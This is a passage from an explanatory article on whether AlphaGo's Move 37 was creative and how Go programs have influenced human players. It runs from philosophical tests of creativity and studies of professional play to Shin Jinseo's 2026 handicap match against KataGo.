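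Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the style or rules so that people can have ideas they couldn't have had before.

Move 37 looks like exploratory creativity. AlphaGo played by the ordinary rules and found a good point that strong players had learned to dismiss. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy seems to agree. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Move 37*, a secondary source, he thinks the move did not achieve transformational creativity.

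Halina goes further and says AlphaGo can "transform a conceptual space" in ways that seem unavailable to human minds. Her examples are conventions that the program broke, such as the proverb that the second line is the route to defeat. The disagreement is mostly about whether the space is the rules of Go, which AlphaGo left unchanged, or the accepted wisdom about good play, some of which it changed. Even in the second case, a professional could always have considered a fifth-line shoulder hit, so "exploratory" seems the better label for Move 37.

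Hassabis sets a higher standard for what he calls true invention. A system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than a new strategy within it.

### Does the process matter?

Boden's test applies to the product, but Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, also examines how AlphaGo arrived at its moves, using standards from research on animals. In one experiment, a raven had to reach food hanging from a long string. After a few pecks, it pulled up a length of string, stepped on the slack and reached down for more, repeating the sequence without error until it had the food.

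Psychologists call this insight if the animal reaches the whole solution without trial and error. Halina names two abilities that they consider critical:

- **Mental simulation.** The animal tries out actions in its head before acting. AlphaGo's tree search resembles this, because it examines continuations before placing a stone.
- **General understanding.** The animal knows about properties such as weight and rigidity, which also matter in other problems. AlphaGo has nothing comparable, because its model of the world covers only Go.

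She concludes that AlphaGo's process differs from animal insight, not that the program is uncreative. Silver conceded much the same limitation when he said that people can adapt to a change in a game's rules without needing another 2,000 years.

Wu's comments complicate any attempt to judge Move 37's creativity by the process that produced it, because the move could then be creative when AlphaGo plays it and routine when KataGo does. A recent KataGo network gives Move 37 a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. That isn't directly comparable with AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000, which was a forecast of human play, but it means that one program can discover through search a move that another rates as a strong candidate before searching. Wu also thinks the difficulty lay in judging the resulting positions rather than calculating tactics.

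Some philosophers think creativity requires more than an unusual process. Berys Gaut requires a purpose, some understanding beyond mechanical search, judgement, and an ability to evaluate the work. Without a condition like these, a geological process that makes a new and beautiful crystal would count as creative.

AlphaGo does better on this list than the crystal. It evaluated positions, and it chose Move 37 because its search favoured the move, not by accident. DeepMind gave it the goal of winning, and the rules of Go gave Lee the same goal, but Lee had chosen to play Go and could care about things other than winning, such as the beauty of a game. It is harder to say whether AlphaGo understood anything, and one good move can't settle that. Calling Move 37 creative is much easier to defend than calling AlphaGo a creative player.

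### Did human players become more inventive?

At first, professionals described AlphaGo's influence as liberating. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes Zhou Ruiyang as saying that its play "makes us feel more free". It also describes an early invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point, where the two third lines cross. Players had avoided it in the opening because the textbook continuation gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, and by April 2017 at least one professional had tried its version in an official game.

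The best-known study of what happened next is by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in PNAS in 2023. They compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with a superhuman Go program's choices. Professionals made better decisions after such programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good play.

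This suggests that the programs encouraged people to explore, but comparing periods can't prove it. The measures also can't easily distinguish invention from copying. A player who memorises a program's move will score well when a similar program evaluates the move, and it will count as novel if no human has played it before.

A natural experiment gives stronger evidence that the programs caused the improvement. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) review a study in which Korean players in the army who had no access to the new software did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Another study they review found that move quality rose by about two percentage points in under two years after a free program appeared in 2017, with larger gains among younger players. Neither result shows that the players had more ideas of their own.

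Go players probably copy AI programs a lot. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a self-taught program. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train daily by reproducing KataGo's suggestions instead of developing their own style.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines the first two moves of 118,348 human games played from 1600 to 2024. It measures how much the distribution of those moves changed from one period to the next. The change spiked in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The new openings of the early 20th century brought a far larger change.

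The first two moves of a game are a narrow sample, since a 3-3 invasion or a shoulder hit comes later. But Beheim found the same spike and decline in moves three to five, and a map of the first 50 moves of games showed no new clusters. His results and Shin's are compatible if players changed many details within familiar openings. His results are also evidence against Ke Jie's remark, made around the start of 2017 when AlphaGo Master was beating top professionals online, that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Programs that had never seen a human game came to prefer many of the openings that people had already settled on.

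Lee is unhappy with the result. "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he said in an MIT Technology Review article that towforce (2026) quoted on the forum TalkChess. The Go teacher Nate Morse is more positive in an interview with Lantz in *go lives*. He thinks the main lesson was that a player can break off any standard sequence early if the rest of the board justifies it. A player can't learn to do that just by copying moves.

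### "Move 37" as a phrase

In January 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, defined "Move 37" in general terms as when an AI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) discovers actions that are "new, surprising, and secretly brilliant even to expert humans". This is close to Boden's test, but Karpathy also thinks that such discoveries can come only from large-scale reinforcement learning, not from imitating experts.

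The original Move 37 only partly supports him. Imitation alone would almost never have produced it. But AlphaGo also needed its search, which the definition leaves out, and the network trained to imitate human players still guided that search.

People also use the phrase without Karpathy's condition. Hassabis writes that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, "had its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve has a language model write many variations of a program and keeps the ones that score well, which doesn't require training the model on the problem by reinforcement learning. Like AlphaGo, it uses a search and an automatic score.

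*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) uses Move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that machines have and humans lack. The paper aims to find more such knowledge and pass it on to people. Takemiya's games make the move an awkward example, and Wu doesn't think it was fundamentally different from a surprising move by a top professional. He thinks programs have the same sort of intuition as people, only much better.

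Wu was replying to someone who often used "Move 37" as shorthand for ideas no human would consider, but knew almost nothing about the move. This person offered up to $100 for a good explanation, partly to find out whether people could understand a superhuman AI's strategies. Wu doubted that anyone could usefully explain the move in words, because it depends on a feel for which positions are better. He thought modern professionals might have gained some of that feel by practising with programs. Another participant compared the phrase "Move 37" to "let them eat cake", which is still a useful reference even though Marie Antoinette never said it.

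### Move 78 and human resistance

Move 78 came to stand for the possibility that a person could still beat the machine. But when Lee explained his retirement to the New York Times in 2024, he said that losing to AI had meant "my entire world was collapsing" and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

In December 2019, a month after announcing his retirement, Lee played a farewell match against HanDol, a program by the Korean company NHN. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap, then lost an even game and another with two stones. Because of that first win, game four against AlphaGo could be the last time a person beat a strong program in a public match, as people sometimes claim, only if handicap games are excluded.

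In May 2021 Lee sold a non-fungible token of his win in game four, a certificate of ownership recorded on a blockchain, for 60 ether, then worth about $210,000. Greg Kohs's film *AlphaGo* had already brought Move 78 to a large audience. Benjamín Labatut's novel *The MANIAC* (2023), which is mostly about the mathematician John von Neumann, ends with the match in Seoul.

The tone had changed by the tenth anniversary. On 9 March 2026, Lee returned to the Four Seasons Hotel for an event with Enhans, which was launching a system for running AI agents. The video description that tapio (2026) posted on TalkChess refers to a shift from "confrontation" to "collaboration". Lee called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" in a statement that Hassabis published the next day.

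### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin Jinseo won his two-stone match against KataGo, played in Seoul in July 2026, by two games to one.

| Game | Date (2026) | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The handicap was large at this level. Morse puts it at about 18 points, and a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), gives Shin a 99 per cent win rate at the start of game three. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games.

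Even so, few people expected Shin to win. According to the newspaper's report on game one, he had never beaten a program with two stones in practice, only with three. Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90 per cent of its faster, casual games against professionals at two stones. Cheon (천, 2026) describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

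KataGo's second stone in game one, move 3 by the newspaper's count, was a surprise rather like Move 37. It was so unusual that Shin felt all his preparation was useless and wanted to ask for a restart. He said it affected him mentally for the rest of the game.

In game two Shin chose a huge, complicated corner sequence that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse explains that Shin had memorised the correct moves by studying with KataGo, which helped him beat it. Shin is also known for playing like a program, and his moves match AI suggestions 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent.

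This was nearly the reverse of Lee's win. Lee was behind in an even game and needed complications, while Shin began far ahead and mostly tried to avoid them. In game three, Shin gave back only about seven points of his starting advantage, roughly what White receives as compensation in an even game. On paper, then, he could almost have matched KataGo without a handicap, a possibility Morse raises but doesn't believe.

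Some of the coverage left out this difference. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) omits the handicap and calls the series a "3-hour match", although game two alone lasted almost five hours. The Korean headline of Kwon (권, 2026), *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*, alludes to Move 78 with a pun on Shin's surname, which sounds like the word for "god" in "divine move".

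Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of several good-looking positions was best. Wu likewise says that professionals can still occasionally out-calculate the top programs in sharp fights, but don't beat them through better judgement. The two moves from 2016 fit this pattern, since Move 37 depended on judgement and Move 78 on a complicated fight that AlphaGo misread.

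The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year with KataGo on stronger settings. Next time they may let it search for moves during its opponent's turn and enable its full handicap mode.
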